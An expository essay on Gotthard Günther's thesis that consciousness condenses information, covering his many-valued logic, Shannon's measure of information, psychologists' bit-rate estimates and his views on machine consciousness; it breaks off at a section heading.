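# Gotthard Günther's essay "Bewußtsein als Informationsraffer": consciousness as a condenser of information

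## The essay, its author and its journal

"Bewußtsein als Informationsraffer" is a short essay by the philosopher Gotthard Günther (1900–1984), published in the German journal *Grundlagenstudien aus Kybernetik und Geisteswissenschaft* in the late 1960s. The title means roughly "Consciousness as a condenser of information". *Informationsraffer* is not an ordinary German word. It combines *Information* with *Raffer*, something that gathers, from the verb *raffen*, which means to gather something up so that it takes less room. One can *raffen* a curtain into folds, or a long report into a page.

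Most German speakers know the ending *-raffer* from one other word, *Zeitraffer*, the term for time-lapse film. If a camera photographs an opening flower once a minute and the film is shown at twenty-four frames a second, twelve hours pass in thirty seconds. The comparison is useful but can mislead a little. Time-lapse makes visible a movement too slow for the eye, but it leaves out whatever happened between exposures. A condenser of information might likewise discard most of its material, or it might keep everything and pack it tighter. The word covers both, and the difference matters a great deal for a theory of consciousness.

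### Publication

The likely citation is volume 10, number 1, 1969. The year fits the journal's numbering, but the issue number is unconfirmed. EconBiz, the catalogue of the German National Library of Economics, lists an index to volumes 1 to 20 for the years 1960 to 1979, which puts volume 10 in 1969 if the journal published one volume a year.

Günther left the essay out of the two volumes of his collected papers that could have included it. The Hamburg publisher Felix Meiner published the papers in three volumes between 1976 and 1980, under the title *Beiträge zur Grundlegung einer operationsfähigen Dialektik* ("Contributions to the Foundation of an Operational Dialectic"). The first volume ends too early to include the essay, since it covers work from 1937 to 1966, according to the preliminary note in Günther's second volume (1979). The essay is not listed in the contents of the second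 volume or the third (1980).

The essay's date cannot have kept it out of the collection, because the third volume reprints papers from 1967, 1968 and 1970. Its subject is a more likely reason. An essay on consciousness would have fit best in the first volume, which is about reflection and the structure of thought, while the third is mainly about history and technology. But the second volume opens with five papers that its preliminary note describes as supplements to the first, so Günther or his publisher could have included the essay there.

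The third volume also has a bibliography of Günther's writings, on pages 305 to 310, which is the obvious place to check the issue and page numbers. Kai Lorenz, in the bibliography that follows his *Interview mit Heinz von Foerster*, counts 89 entries in it, including reprints and new editions as separate entries. The list is supposed to be complete, but Lorenz adds a missing article that Günther published in August 1938 in *Bücherkunde*, a periodical of the Nazi party's office for literature.

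### Günther's route to cybernetics

Günther came to information theory through Hegel. He studied Chinese, Sanskrit and Indology alongside philosophy. According to von Goldammer's *About Gotthard Günther*, Günther's doctoral thesis was the first version of his 1933 book, *Grundzüge einer neuen Theorie des Denkens in Hegels Logik* ("Outline of a New Theory of Thinking in Hegel's Logic"). He took from Hegel a lifelong interest in what he called reflection, in which a subject represents the world and then represents its own representing.

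Günther's 1933 book contained no modern logic. Max Bense, a philosopher at Stuttgart who wrote the afterword to Günther's third volume, noticed that the earlier book's references omit Boole, Frege and Russell, and suspected that Günther had left them out on purpose. Mathematics entered Günther's work later, mostly in America.

Günther's wife, Marie Günther-Hendel, was a Jewish teacher who had left Germany in 1933 and founded a free school in Italy. He followed her in 1938 according to von Goldammer, or in 1937 according to other biographies. He reached the United States in 1940 by way of South Africa and became a citizen in 1948. Around 1960 he took up a research post at the University of Illinois in Urbana, in the Biological Computer Laboratory, which the physicist Heinz von Foerster ran within the department of electrical engineering. Its staff studied how living things perceive and organise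 themselves, partly in the hope of building machines on the same principles. The laboratory existed from 1957 to 1976, according to vordenker (2003), an online archive of Günther's work. Günther stayed until he retired in 1972, so he wrote the essay there if it dates from 1969.

He seems to have enjoyed the oddity of this. Bense remarks on the comfortable tone in which Günther's autobiography mentions that he ended his career as professor of "biological computer logic". Even more oddly, the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research sponsored *Strukturelle Minimalbedingungen einer Theorie des objektiven Geistes* (Günther, 1968), which set out formal conditions for a theory of what Hegel called objective spirit, meaning mind as it exists in laws and institutions.

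Günther's logic helps explain why an engineering laboratory would want a Hegel scholar. Ordinary logic has two values, true and false, and negation swaps them. Günther thought this logic could describe objects but not the subject who describes them. In a 1962 paper for sociologists, which he reprinted in the third volume, he explained the point with a mirror. A person facing a mirror cannot see their back in it without moving. Adding a second mirror, which works exactly like the first, solves the problem. Two-valued logic is like the single mirror. Günther proposed adding a third value, which exchanges places with the second just as the second does with the first, then a fourth, and so on without limit. Such a logic is called many-valued, and in Günther's version the extra values stand for subjects.

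The analogy makes the extension look natural, but it takes a separate argument to show that the extra values stand for subjects and aren't just three or four more symbols with rules attached. If they do stand for subjects, one can write subjectivity down and calculate with it, so a laboratory interested in thinking machines had good reason to pay for the attempt. Günther had already published a short book on the prospect, *Das Bewußtsein der Maschinen* ("The Consciousness of Machines"), which vordenker lists as 107 pages, with a first printing of 3,000 copies in 1957.

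### The journal

The journal's name translates as "Foundational Studies from Cybernetics and the Humanities". Pairing the two fields was provocative in 1960, when the journal began. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named cybernetics and defined it in 1948 as the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Its standard example is the thermostat, which measures a room's temperature, compares it with a set value, switches the heating on or off, and then measures again. A hand reaching for a cup corrects itself in the same way. Cyberneticians expected one theory to cover both, because the signal matters in such a loop and the material that carries it does not. *Geisteswissenschaft* is the German term for the study of texts, history and ideas, which people usually defined by its difference from natural science.

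The journal aimed to carry mathematics across that line. EconBiz lists it as a quarterly that published articles in German, English, French and Esperanto, and that added the side title "Humankybernetik" (human cybernetics) in 1982. Its editorial office was at first in Stuttgart, where Bense taught and had begun to apply measures of information to works of art. The psychologist and educational theorist Helmar Frank belonged to the same circle, and the journal regularly covered his attempts to measure in bits how much a person can take in. An author writing there about consciousness and information could therefore expect readers to think of information as a measurable quantity.

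Günther was with the journal from its first year. In 1960 he published a preliminary report there on a generalised form of his many-valued logic, and Bense's afterword gives some idea of its contents. The ordinary connectives "and" and "or" take two truth values and return one of them. Günther had found functions that refuse the choice between two values by returning a third. He called them transjunctions and worked out their theory in a long report of 1962. He took such a function, which a strict two-valued logician would consider a mistake, as the formal sign of a subject, who can decline a question as well as answer it.

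Bense also singled out the use of information theory in the 1960 report as highly innovative. Günther had thus already brought logic and information theory together in the same journal some nine years before the essay on consciousness. He had also written "Information, Communication and Many-valued Logic", one of the five papers that open his second volume.

### Bits, compression and meaning

The theory in question is Claude Shannon's. Shannon was a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, and in 1948 he published a way to measure how much information a message carries. The measure depends only on how probable the message was. A message with probability $p$ carries

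$$\log_2 \frac{1}{p}$$

units, and the unit is the bit. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit if both answers were equally likely. With eight equally likely messages each has probability 1/8, and so each carries three bits. This agrees with common sense: three yes-or-no questions, each of which halves the field, are enough to pick one item out of eight.

Some messages can be more likely than others, as when a weather station sends one of eight reports each day from a place where the weather rarely changes.

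| Report | Probability | Bits carried | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Cloudy | 1/4 | 2 | 10 |
| Rain | 1/8 | 3 | 110 |
| Fog | 1/16 | 4 | 1110 |
| Snow, sleet, hail, storm | 1/64 each | 6 each | 111100, 111101, 111110, 111111 |

A clerk who ignores how often each kind of weather occurs gives every report a three-digit binary code and sends 192 digits in 64 days. The codes in the table use one digit for a clear day and six for a hailstorm. In a typical stretch of 64 days, they take 32 digits for clear days, 32 for cloudy ones, 24 for rain, 16 for fog and 24 for the four rare kinds of weather, for a total of 128, or two a day on average. The receiver can still recover every report exactly, without gaps between the codes, because no code in the table is the beginning of another.

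Two digits a day is also the best that anyone can do here. Shannon defined the average information of a source, its entropy, as

$$H = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{1}{p_i}$$

and for this station $H$ comes to exactly two bits. He proved that no code from which the receiver can recover every message uses fewer binary digits on average than the entropy of the source. This is compression without loss. It works by exploiting regularity, and it stops when the regularity runs out.

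To reduce the traffic further, the clerk has to discard some information. The station could send one digit a day, 0 for clear and 1 for anything else. That halves the traffic again, to 64 digits in 64 days, but the receiver can't tell fog from hail. Engineers call this lossy compression, and time-lapse film is an example. Whether the loss matters depends on what the receiver wanted to know, so someone has to decide which differences matter before anyone can calculate how few digits are needed to send them.

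Shannon openly acknowledged that his measure ignores meaning. He intended it to, since a telephone company has to carry whatever its customers say. A coin toss carries one bit, and so does the verdict in a murder trial if acquittal and conviction were equally likely. Random letters carry about 4.7 bits each, whereas Shannon later estimated about one bit per letter for ordinary English, because so much of it is predictable. Gibberish therefore carries several times as much information per letter as prose. That result is fine as long as "information" means what Shannon defined. It becomes a problem when someone infers what a mind has understood from the number of bits in it, and a thesis about consciousness and information makes that inference very tempting.

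Günther's views on meaning are in tension with a pure count of symbols, though he stated them most clearly ten years after the likely date of the essay. In the preface to his second volume, he complains that exact artificial languages lack the ambiguity that gives everyday speech its depth, and retells a joke about a computer that translates the proverb "out of sight, out of mind" as "invisible idiot". He then turns to double negation. In ordinary logic, "not not $p$" is the same as $p$. Günther, following Hegel, denies that it is quite the same $p$, because the statement has passed through its own denial and acquired what he calls a history of reflection. On Shannon's measure, a person who already knows $p$ learns zero bits from hearing that it is not the case that not $p$.

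## The thesis that consciousness condenses information

The text of the essay was not available for study, and no later work that quotes or summarises it was found, so any account of its argument has to be a reconstruction. Günther did explain the word *Informationsraffer* in another work of the same years, *Kritische Bemerkungen zur gegenwärtigen Wissenschaftstheorie* ("Critical Remarks on the Current Theory of Science") (Günther 2004). There he calls consciousness an *Informationsraffer*, says that self-consciousness is one to an even greater degree, and argues for both claims. The 2004 date is that of the online edition; the article first appeared in 1968 in the sociological journal *Soziale Welt*, as an attack on the philosopher and social theorist Jürgen Habermas.

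The article is good evidence for what Günther meant by the word around 1968, but weaker evidence for the essay's argument, since the essay may have used other figures or answered someone else. Günther reprinted the article in the second volume of his collected papers. He may have had another reason to leave the essay out, then, because the volume already contained the thesis.

### The quarrel with Habermas

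In *Zur Logik der Sozialwissenschaften* ("On the Logic of the Social Sciences", 1967), Habermas accepted a division between two kinds of knowledge. The natural sciences analyse and look for laws, while history and the humanities are hermeneutic, meaning that they interpret meaning in context. Sociology does some of each and doesn't fit easily into either group. Günther suspected that the whole problem was spurious. Habermas had challenged anyone who denied the division to show that the interpretive disciplines fit entirely under the general method of the empirical sciences. Günther thought this challenge was badly framed, because mathematics is neither interpretive nor empirical, and an exact logic of the humanities might contain the logic of physics rather than the reverse.

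Günther traced the division back to Kant. On his reading, Kant places a thinking subject opposite an existing object and makes both unknowable in themselves. The subject has an image of the world and can ask whether the image is valid, but it cannot find out how the image came about. Günther took from Fichte and Hegel the idea that consciousness is the activity of making the image, not the finished image. This activity runs in only one direction. A person can think about a stone and also about themselves, but the stone can't think about the person. Günther held that two-valued logic does not capture this, because it treats image and original as interchangeable.

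*Raffer* suits this view because it names something that gathers. The word leaves open what the gathering is for and why anything in the universe should have begun to do it, and Günther answers with an arithmetical argument.

### Too much information

Günther starts from a physical limit. In 1962 the mathematician Hans Bremermann calculated that matter cannot transmit information faster than $2 \times 10^{47}$ bits per gram per second. Günther compares this figure with two far larger numbers: the roughly $10^{120}$ possible lines of play in chess, and the about $10^{3000}$ possible patterns in a mosaic of 100 by 100 black or white cells. He calls even these numbers small compared with those that occur in living things and societies.

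His main example comes from the British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby. Suppose an animal has a sense organ with a million receptors, each either on or off, and an organ of action with a million units that are also on or off. Each organ then has $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible states. A rule that connects them has to name one state of the second organ for every state of the first, so the number of possible rules is

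$$\left(2^{1{,}000{,}000}\right)^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}}$$

The information needed to pick out one of these rules is the logarithm of that number to base 2:

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 2^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 10^{301{,}036} \text{ bits}$$

Günther gives the figure as at least $10^{300{,}000}$ and agrees with Ashby that Bremermann's limit is almost infinitesimal by comparison. Adding more brain or machinery does not help. A device that performs one operation every microsecond takes a few hours to perform $10^{10}$ operations, but about three million years to perform $10^{20}$. But people eat, drink, have children and found states, so they must be coping with the information somehow. Günther concludes that the need to do so is the evolutionary reason why consciousness arose in the universe.

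The argument is weaker than its numbers make it look. The figures for chess and the mosaic count possibilities, not bits. Any one mosaic carries at most 10,000 bits, one per cell, which is a trivial amount to store. The number of possibilities matters only to someone who has to go through them one at a time. Ashby's figure is in bits, but it is the number of bits needed to specify an arbitrary rule with no pattern, and no animal needs such a rule. If each unit of the second organ instead copies one receptor in the first, the rule is much shorter. Naming one receptor out of a million takes about 20 bits, so the complete rule takes about 20 million bits, or 2.5 megabytes. Regularity in the rule therefore removes nearly all of the information load without any contribution from consciousness.

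Oak trees and bacteria cope with their surroundings well enough to take in food and reproduce, yet few people would credit them with consciousness. The argument shows that an organism has to exploit structure in its surroundings, but not that it has to be conscious to do so. Günther's wording partly allows for this, since he calls interpretive understanding the most comprehensive method of condensing, which implies that there are less comprehensive ones. His list of human achievements also ends with societies and states, which much more plausibly require consciousness.

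### What understanding does

Günther defines understanding as a way of dealing with information too plentiful to handle as a quantity. The mind picks out only the structural properties relevant to the case at hand. The structure then stands for all the material that satisfies its conditions.

A doctor who diagnoses measles does something like this. The doctor ignores the patient's eye colour and the position of each spot, and attends to the fever, the cough and the way the rash spreads. The diagnosis applies to every patient who fits it, and it lets the doctor use what medicine knows about the course of the illness. A complete photographic record of the skin would contain far more bits but be much less useful.

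The thesis about consciousness bears on the quarrel with Habermas. If understanding is a method of reducing information, it meets a need that can be described in numbers, and the supposed gulf between counting and interpreting disappears. Günther wrote that the problem of understanding is ultimately just the problem of information reduction, and he knew that scholars in the humanities would find this heretical. In support, he cited Hegel, who had written that compound numbers and figures allow many relations at once, so that only an explanation can settle which is meant. Günther identified this explanation with what his contemporaries called hermeneutic understanding.

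Günther also claims that a greater quantity of information allows a deeper understanding to grow from it, which fits poorly with the picture of information as a burden. This is true in codebreaking, for example. If someone replaces each letter of an English message with another letter, a message of ten letters usually has many possible solutions, while one of a few hundred normally has only one. The longer message takes more work, but the extra text makes it possible to identify the right solution. But a million tosses of a fair coin give no deeper understanding than a thousand, so quantity helps only where there is a pattern to find. Günther says that consciousness exploits "peculiar relations" between the accumulation of information and the growth of structure. He does not explain these relations, and describes the whole passage as fleeting hints. An essay on the same subject a year later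 would have been a natural place to say more.

### What the psychologists had measured

Readers of *Grundlagenstudien aus Kybernetik und Geisteswissenschaft* knew a different set of numbers. In 1963 Helmar Frank published a flow diagram, called an "Organogramm", of the human being as a system that handles information. Smith (2002) summarises it in English in *Lecturer's Précis*. About 100 billion bits per second reach the organism, and most of them go unattended. The visual pathway carries 10 million bits per second and the auditory pathway 100,000. Perception organises and recognises this material, and the results become conscious at about 16 bits per second. Short-term memory holds about 160 bits and transfers less than one bit per second to long-term memory.

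Sight and hearing together therefore deliver

$$\frac{10{,}000{,}000 + 100{,}000}{16} \approx 630{,}000$$

times as much information as becomes conscious. At 16 bits per second, the short-term store fills in 160/16 = 10 seconds, which one can take as the span of the conscious present. Long-term memory gains very little. Over a waking day of sixteen hours, it would take in fewer than 57,600 bits, or about 7 kilobytes.

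In the other direction, the diagram shows four output channels that expand simple central instructions into large flows of information to the muscles. A decision to pick up a cup may take very few bits, but the hand needs many more to carry it out.

Psychologists estimated figures of this kind with identification tasks. Smith places Frank's diagram in a line of work that includes Klemmer and Frick's 1953 experiments on dot patterns and that George Miller made famous with his 1956 paper on "the magical number seven". In a typical task, the experimenter plays one of eight equally likely tones and asks the listener which it was. A listener who is always right has taken in three bits per tone. With more tones, the listener starts to make mistakes, and the experimenter subtracts the information lost through those mistakes. When the tones or pictures follow one another quickly, the same calculation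 gives a rate in bits per second.

Information psychologists usually justified the figure of 16 differently, by the length of a subjective moment. Above about sixteen events per second, separate pictures begin to merge into movement and separate clicks into a low tone. If each moment allows one yes-or-no distinction, the rate is 16 bits per second. The merging is real, but the limit of one distinction per moment is an assumption. The ten-second present may be one too. If the figure of 160 bits came from multiplying 16 by an assumed ten seconds, dividing 160 by 16 only gives back those ten seconds.

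The optic nerve has roughly a million fibres, so 10 million bits per second works out at ten bits per second per fibre. That is closer to an estimate of the nerve's capacity than to a measurement of what anyone sees. The ratio of 630,000 to one therefore compares what nerves could carry with what a person can distinguish. The gap is surely enormous, but the exact figure is not very reliable.

The gap is wider in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), in which Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate how much information human behaviour expresses. A fast typist produces about 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second, which is about ten bits per second at Shannon's rate of about one bit per letter. Zheng and Meister put sensory input at about a billion bits per second, so the ratio is about a hundred million to one. Their input figure is a hundred times Frank's figure for vision, mainly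 because they count at the light-sensitive cells of the eye and not farther along the pathway. Because they measure behaviour and not awareness, their ten bits per second is weaker support for Frank's 16 than it appears. They also suggest that ten bits per second is enough to live on because human ancestors occupied a niche where the world changes slowly. Günther's view is nearly the opposite, since he thinks the world presents its inhabitants with an impossible quantity of information.

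There is no evidence that Günther used Frank's figures. Günther's critique of Habermas draws on Bremermann and Ashby and does not mention Frank, and the two sets of numbers support different arguments. Ten million bits per second is far below the physical limit, since Bremermann's limit allows a single gram of matter about $10^{40}$ times as much. Günther argues that no physical system could cope by growing larger, whereas Frank's diagram shows a bottleneck inside one particular system, the human being.

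Frank's diagram also raises a difficulty for Günther's thesis. Most of the reduction takes place in perception, before anything becomes conscious, so consciousness receives information that perception has already condensed. To keep the thesis, one would have to count perception as part of consciousness or argue that consciousness condenses this information further. Günther's emphasis on understanding fits the second option better. After perception has reduced the information about the rash, the doctor still has to recognise it as measles.

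### Four ways to condense a mosaic

"Condensing" could mean at least four things here, and Günther's mosaic of 10,000 black or white cells helps tell them apart. Sending the mosaic without any condensing takes 10,000 bits.

| Operation | Applied to the mosaic | Bits sent | What the receiver can rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting | Send one corner of 10 by 10 cells | 100 | That corner exactly, and nothing else |
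| Recoding without loss | The mosaic always shows one black rectangle on white, so send its position and size | 25 | Every cell |
| Discarding detail | Divide the mosaic into 100 blocks and send the commoner colour of each | 100 | A coarse version of the whole |
| Forming a super-sign | The cells form a handwritten capital letter, so send its name | 5 | The letter, but not the handwriting |

A super-sign (*Superzeichen*), a term from information psychology, is one sign that stands for a group of simpler ones. Reading depends on super-signs, since strokes make up letters, letters make up words, and a practised reader takes in the word. A super-sign need not lose any information. Someone who has to remember the binary digits 101001110 can group them in threes and remember 516 instead, since 101 is five, 001 is one and 110 is six. The number of bits is the same, but the person now has three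 signs to remember instead of nine. Super-signs differ in kind from the other operations because they reduce the number of things a person has to keep in mind.

Günther cannot mean only recoding without loss. His definition of understanding implies that the mind leaves behind properties that are not relevant to a given case, and he calls the process reduction. Simple selection does not fit well either, because the mind in his account picks out properties of the whole, whereas someone who keeps one corner of the mosaic has only looked at less of it. The mind does discard detail, but that does not explain how what remains can stand in for the rest.

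The super-sign comes closest, because Günther's structure stands for all the material that meets its conditions, as the name of a letter stands for every handwritten version of it. He does not use the word *Superzeichen* in the critique, and crediting him with Frank's theory would be a mistake. He describes a lossy selection of relevant structure, which then represents many cases. This also settles the ambiguity in the comparison with time-lapse film, because Günther's condenser has to identify what is relevant, whereas the film keeps one picture a minute whatever the flower is doing.

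### The file-compression program

A file compression program also condenses information, but hardly anyone thinks it is conscious. If the thesis is that condensing information is enough to make something conscious, it has to be wrong.

One reply is that Günther says consciousness is a condenser of information and that it arose because condensing was needed. It does not follow that every condenser is conscious. This reply works, but it turns the thesis into a claim about what consciousness is good for and leaves open how a conscious condenser differs from any other.

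Günther's definition of understanding explains part of the difference between consciousness and a compression program. An ordinary compression program for text keeps every character, regardless of whether it matters. A program that compresses photographs discards detail, but its designers decided in advance which details people tend not to notice. Neither program works out what is relevant in the particular case.

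This does not fully support Günther's thesis, because a thermostat also comes close to satisfying his definition word for word. The air in a room has a vast number of possible molecular arrangements, but the thermostat responds only to temperature, the one property relevant to heating the room. A reading of 20 degrees stands for every arrangement that would produce it. One can object that an engineer chose temperature as the relevant property, but natural selection similarly determined much of what animals respond to.

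Günther's critique contains material for a stronger reply, although he does not present it as one. He distinguishes complication, which grows by adding more parts of the same kind, from complexity, by which he means richness of structure. An express locomotive or a four-engined jet is very complicated but has little complexity. A creature of a few cells has fewer parts but much more complexity, because a living cell is a system "reflected into itself". He admits that the example is imprecise, but adds that locomotives and aircraft contain simple feedback devices and still do not qualify. By the same reasoning, a thermostat does not qualify either. He also says that a machine programmed by people does not act, because what happens in it is a series of determined events, whether explosions of gas or calculations. If consciousness is an activity, as he argued against Kant, then the compression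 program does not qualify on this ground either.

The reply therefore has to rest on reflection, which makes condensing possible. A conscious being condenses information about the world and also represents itself doing so, which would explain why Günther ranks self-consciousness as the greater condenser. The weak point is that he never shows why self-representation should improve the condensing. One plausible explanation is that someone who notices they have been attending to the wrong features can change what counts as relevant, while the thermostat will keep measuring temperature even when something else matters more. That explanation goes beyond the critique. According to the critique, self-reflection occurs wherever a place in the universe meets certain exact requirements, which concern only form, not material, but it does not list them.

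## What the thesis means for conscious machines

If consciousness condenses information, then a machine that condenses information well enough might be conscious. About ten years before the essay, Günther (1957) argued in *Das Bewusstsein der Maschinen* that engineers might build something like consciousness, but that no machine could take over a person's own experience of being an "I". The book's second edition (1963) added a long third part that changes the argument considerably.

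### Information between subject and object

Günther thought that Western philosophy had sorted everything into either things or minds. Wiener had written that information is "not matter or energy". Günther agreed and added that it is not mind either, so he counted three basic components of reality: the object, information (including the process that transmits it) and the self-conscious subject.

Günther borrows an example from Ashby to show that information is not matter. A circle drawn in chalk on a blackboard carries the same geometrical information as one drawn in pencil on paper. Günther's claim that information is not mind either is less obvious, because people had always counted remembering, learning and pursuing a goal as things that minds do. By his test, whatever engineers can reproduce in a model does not belong to the subject. If a machine can remember, then memory, or at least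 the part of it that the machine has, was never purely inward.

Günther uses another argument from Ashby to show that the subject will never end up empty, even though each success in engineering moves something out of it and into the middle component. Someone who sees a snake in the grass may learn later that it was a hose, or that they dreamed it, but no evidence could convince them that nobody was there to make the mistake. Machines can therefore become more and more like minds, and more and more of the mind can turn out to be mechanism, but the two never meet, just as the series 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, ... gets arbitrarily close to 1 without reaching it.

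The argument, which goes back to Descartes, is a good reason to think that people can't be wrong that they have experiences. But it does not show that a machine could never have them. Only whoever has an experience can be certain of it in this way, so nobody else could use the argument to find out whether a machine had one.

### What a machine could take over

Günther lists memory, forgetting, spontaneity, decision, learning and intelligence among the abilities that can be transferred to machines. Machines would get only as much of each as statistics and mathematical logic can handle. Their freedom, for example, would be only a choice among given symbols. He writes that the soul itself cannot be measured.

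Günther calls a machine with these abilities a *Bewußtseinsanalogie*, an analogy of consciousness. The idea comes from theology. Augustine had treated human consciousness as an analogy of God's, and Günther asks whether a machine could have the same relation to its maker as human beings have to God. Such a machine would respond to the meaning of a message and not only to physical causes, so people would find it hard to avoid calling its behaviour conscious. But Günther insists that cybernetics does not promise to build human self-consciousness into a mechanism.

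Günther distinguishes consciousness from self-consciousness by their levels of reflection. Consciousness at its simplest is directed at an object and is not aware of itself. Self-consciousness also knows that it differs from the object and can think about that difference. Günther uses three logical values: one for the object, one for simple reflection and one for double reflection, which reflects on the contrast between the other two. Any two of the values form an ordinary two-valued logic, and he assigns each pair to a standpoint. One of these standpoints is the "Thou" (*Du*), another person as one meets them in the world.

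| Pair of values | Standpoint | Value left out |
|---|---|---|
| Object and simple reflection | It: a thing, including a machine | Double reflection |
| Simple and double reflection | I: one's own self | Object |
| Object and double reflection | Thou: another person | Simple reflection |

The last row is the least obvious. We see another person as a body among other bodies, and we credit them with an inner life as deep as our own. But nobody can do another person's thinking for them, so the process itself is missing.

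Günther then looks at a function that takes the values of two statements and returns one of them. Simple reflection beats the object, double reflection beats simple reflection, and the object beats double reflection, as in rock, paper, scissors. Ordinary "and" has a fixed ranking, because one false statement makes the whole combination false. Günther takes the circle as a sign that mind does not rank above matter.

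Günther also draws a conclusion about machines from it. The full table for this function has nine rows. The standpoints of the I and the Thou together cover seven of them, and only the It covers the remaining two. Günther infers that some reflection exists only in things, not in the I or the Thou, and he calls this surplus the subject matter of cybernetics.

The arithmetic is correct for any three symbols, so the conclusion about matter comes entirely from Günther's interpretation of them. If the values stood for red, green and blue, the pairs red–green and green–blue would also leave out the two rows that combine red with blue, but this would imply nothing about matter.

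The early parts of the book add a physical condition. Günther agrees with the sceptics that a coffee grinder will never think, because natural laws determine its behaviour so completely that reasons cannot affect it. The laws of subatomic physics, however, are statistical. In his view, if causes did not fully determine an object's behaviour and meaningful motives settled what happened in the gaps, the object would have consciousness and think.

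This required a new idea of what a machine is. Günther had written about how the concept was changing in a 1952 commentary on the German edition of Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot*, which he reprinted in 1963 as an appendix called "The 'Second' Machine". A footnote elsewhere in the book suggests the kind of machine he expected, quoting the American science-fiction editor John W. Campbell, who thought that electrical transformers and transistors came close to perfection because they have no moving parts and nothing in them wears out.

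Campbell was right about the importance of the transistor, but the transistor did not create the gaps that Günther wanted. Transistors depend on quantum physics, yet engineers design computers so that the same input to the same circuit reliably gives the same result. Gaps would not help much anyway, because a random event does not happen for a reason. A chess program, by contrast, moves its queen out of danger in a fully determined circuit, and we can describe the move in terms of chess without any break in the physics.

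### The machine as another person

The argument in the third part of the book, written for the 1963 edition, no longer depends on the gaps. Günther takes its main idea from Donald MacKay, a British physicist who worked on the brain. People experience their own bodies as leaving more than one possibility open, while an outside observer can treat their brains as completely determined.

Suppose a scientist with perfect knowledge of a woman's brain works out that she will order tea. The prediction may be sound as long as the scientist keeps it secret. If the woman hears it, her brain is no longer in the state on which the prediction was based, and she is free to order coffee. So the scientist can correctly regard her choice as determined, but there is no prediction that she must accept as settled. The same is true of the scientist if the two swap roles.

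Günther concludes from this that asking whether a machine "has" consciousness makes no sense as it stands. He compares it to asking whether the Doge's Palace in Venice is on the left or the right. The palace is on the left for someone coming out of St Mark's Basilica and on the right for someone facing the basilica from the square. Similarly, someone who compares a machine with their own inner life will find it hard to credit the machine with consciousness, while someone who compares it with another person will find its consciousness just as hard to deny if it performs as well as that person.

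Günther adds that people recognise another person's subjectivity but never observe it. Following Hegel, he thinks this recognition has to be mutual. He can therefore say that engineers could in principle rebuild the Thou but never the I.

The 1963 argument rules out moving one's own self into a machine, but it does not rule out a machine with a self of its own. Nobody can transfer their experience of being an I to their neighbour either, yet the neighbour is conscious. If a machine were an I to itself, it would still appear as a Thou to everyone else.

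Günther does not seem to have wanted this result. In Part II he says that a mechanical brain always remains an analogy and never "is" consciousness in the way ours is. In Part III he fully agrees with the Soviet cybernetician I. B. Novik, who held that automata would always remain a link between humans and nature and could never become independent. But Novik's point is about power and dependence, and a being can depend on others and still be conscious.

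### What condensing adds

The book uses information theory much more narrowly than the later thesis does. Günther divides communication into three stages: a process in one person's mind produces a message, physical signals carry it, and a process in another person's mind turns it back into experience. Measurement applies only to the signals. He calls the unit a "Hartley", but his formula uses a base-2 logarithm, so the unit is the bit. On this account, we can learn from counting bits how much passed between two people, but not what either of them did with it.

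By 1968, in the critique of Habermas, Günther was using numbers of bits to explain why consciousness exists. The thesis thus applies information theory beyond the limit that the book had set for it. It also gives consciousness a function more clearly than the book did. The book places the machine between object and subject, and the thesis adds that the machine would have to find the structure that matters in more information than it can handle.

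Günther does not openly conclude that a machine that condensed information in this way would be conscious. He comes closest in the critique, where he sets purely formal requirements for self-reflection that a machine might meet, but he also denies there that a machine programmed by people can act. The engineer Karl Steinbuch offered a simpler answer by explaining mental life as information processing.

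In the 1963 preface, Günther cites the British cybernetician Gordon Pask, who argued that a conscious system must be cognitive, but that a cognitive operation is not in itself an act of consciousness. Condensing information is a cognitive operation, so Pask's distinction, like the example of the file-compression program, is a good reason not to call a machine conscious just because it condenses information.

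Günther's own test implies that if engineers can reproduce condensing in a model, then condensing belongs to information and not to the subject. "Consciousness is a condenser of information" would then describe the part of consciousness that people could share with machines and leave out the part that Günther thought they could not. This reading is probably the best way to make the thesis consistent with the book, but it makes the thesis much less ambitious as a theory of consciousness.

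### Fifteen patterns

Günther's later logic contains an example of how abstraction reduces information. A morphogram is the pattern of sameness and difference that remains when one ignores which values occur in a sequence. The sequences 1,1,2,2 and 3,3,1,1 have the same morphogram because in both, the first two places match, the last two match, and the two pairs differ. The sequence 1,2,1,2 has a different morphogram, although it contains the same values as 1,1,2,2.

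Four places with four available values give $4^4 = 256$ sequences. To count the patterns, we only need to know how many different values each sequence uses.

| Different values used | Patterns | Sequences per pattern | Sequences in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 7 | 12 | 84 |
| 3 | 6 | 24 | 144 |
| 4 | 1 | 24 | 24 |
| Total | 15 | | 256 |

The pattern of 1,1,2,2, for instance, covers twelve sequences, since there are four choices for the first pair and then three for the second. Picking out one of 256 sequences takes 8 bits. Picking out one of 15 patterns takes

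$$\log_2 15 \approx 3.9 \text{ bits}$$

so the description shrinks by about half. What it loses is the identity of the values. Someone who knows only the pattern cannot tell whether the original was 1,1,2,2 or 3,3,1,1.

Günther had a logical reason to care about sequences of four. A table for two statements that can each be true or false has four rows, so a sequence of four values defines a connective such as "and" or "or". With only two values, a connective can have just eight of the fifteen patterns. The other seven need a third or fourth value, and they include the transjunctions, which Günther read as the sign of a subject. One transjunction, with the sequence 1,3,3,2, returns 1 when both statements have the value 1, 2 when both have the value 2, and 3 when they disagree.

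Morphograms also suit his argument about standpoints. If two people face each other across a row of four chairs, one may describe the chairs as left, left, right, right, and the other as right, right, left, left. They label every chair differently but describe the same pattern. A morphogram can preserve what two observers share when each has to use their own labels.

The link with the *Informationsraffer* only illustrates condensing by abstraction. It is not a step in Günther's argument, and it does not strengthen the case for conscious machines. A short program can find the pattern by reading from left to right and renumbering the values in order of appearance, which turns 3,3,1,1 into 1,1,2,2. It can do this without understanding why the pattern matters or having chosen to look for patterns.

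### Knowing and willing

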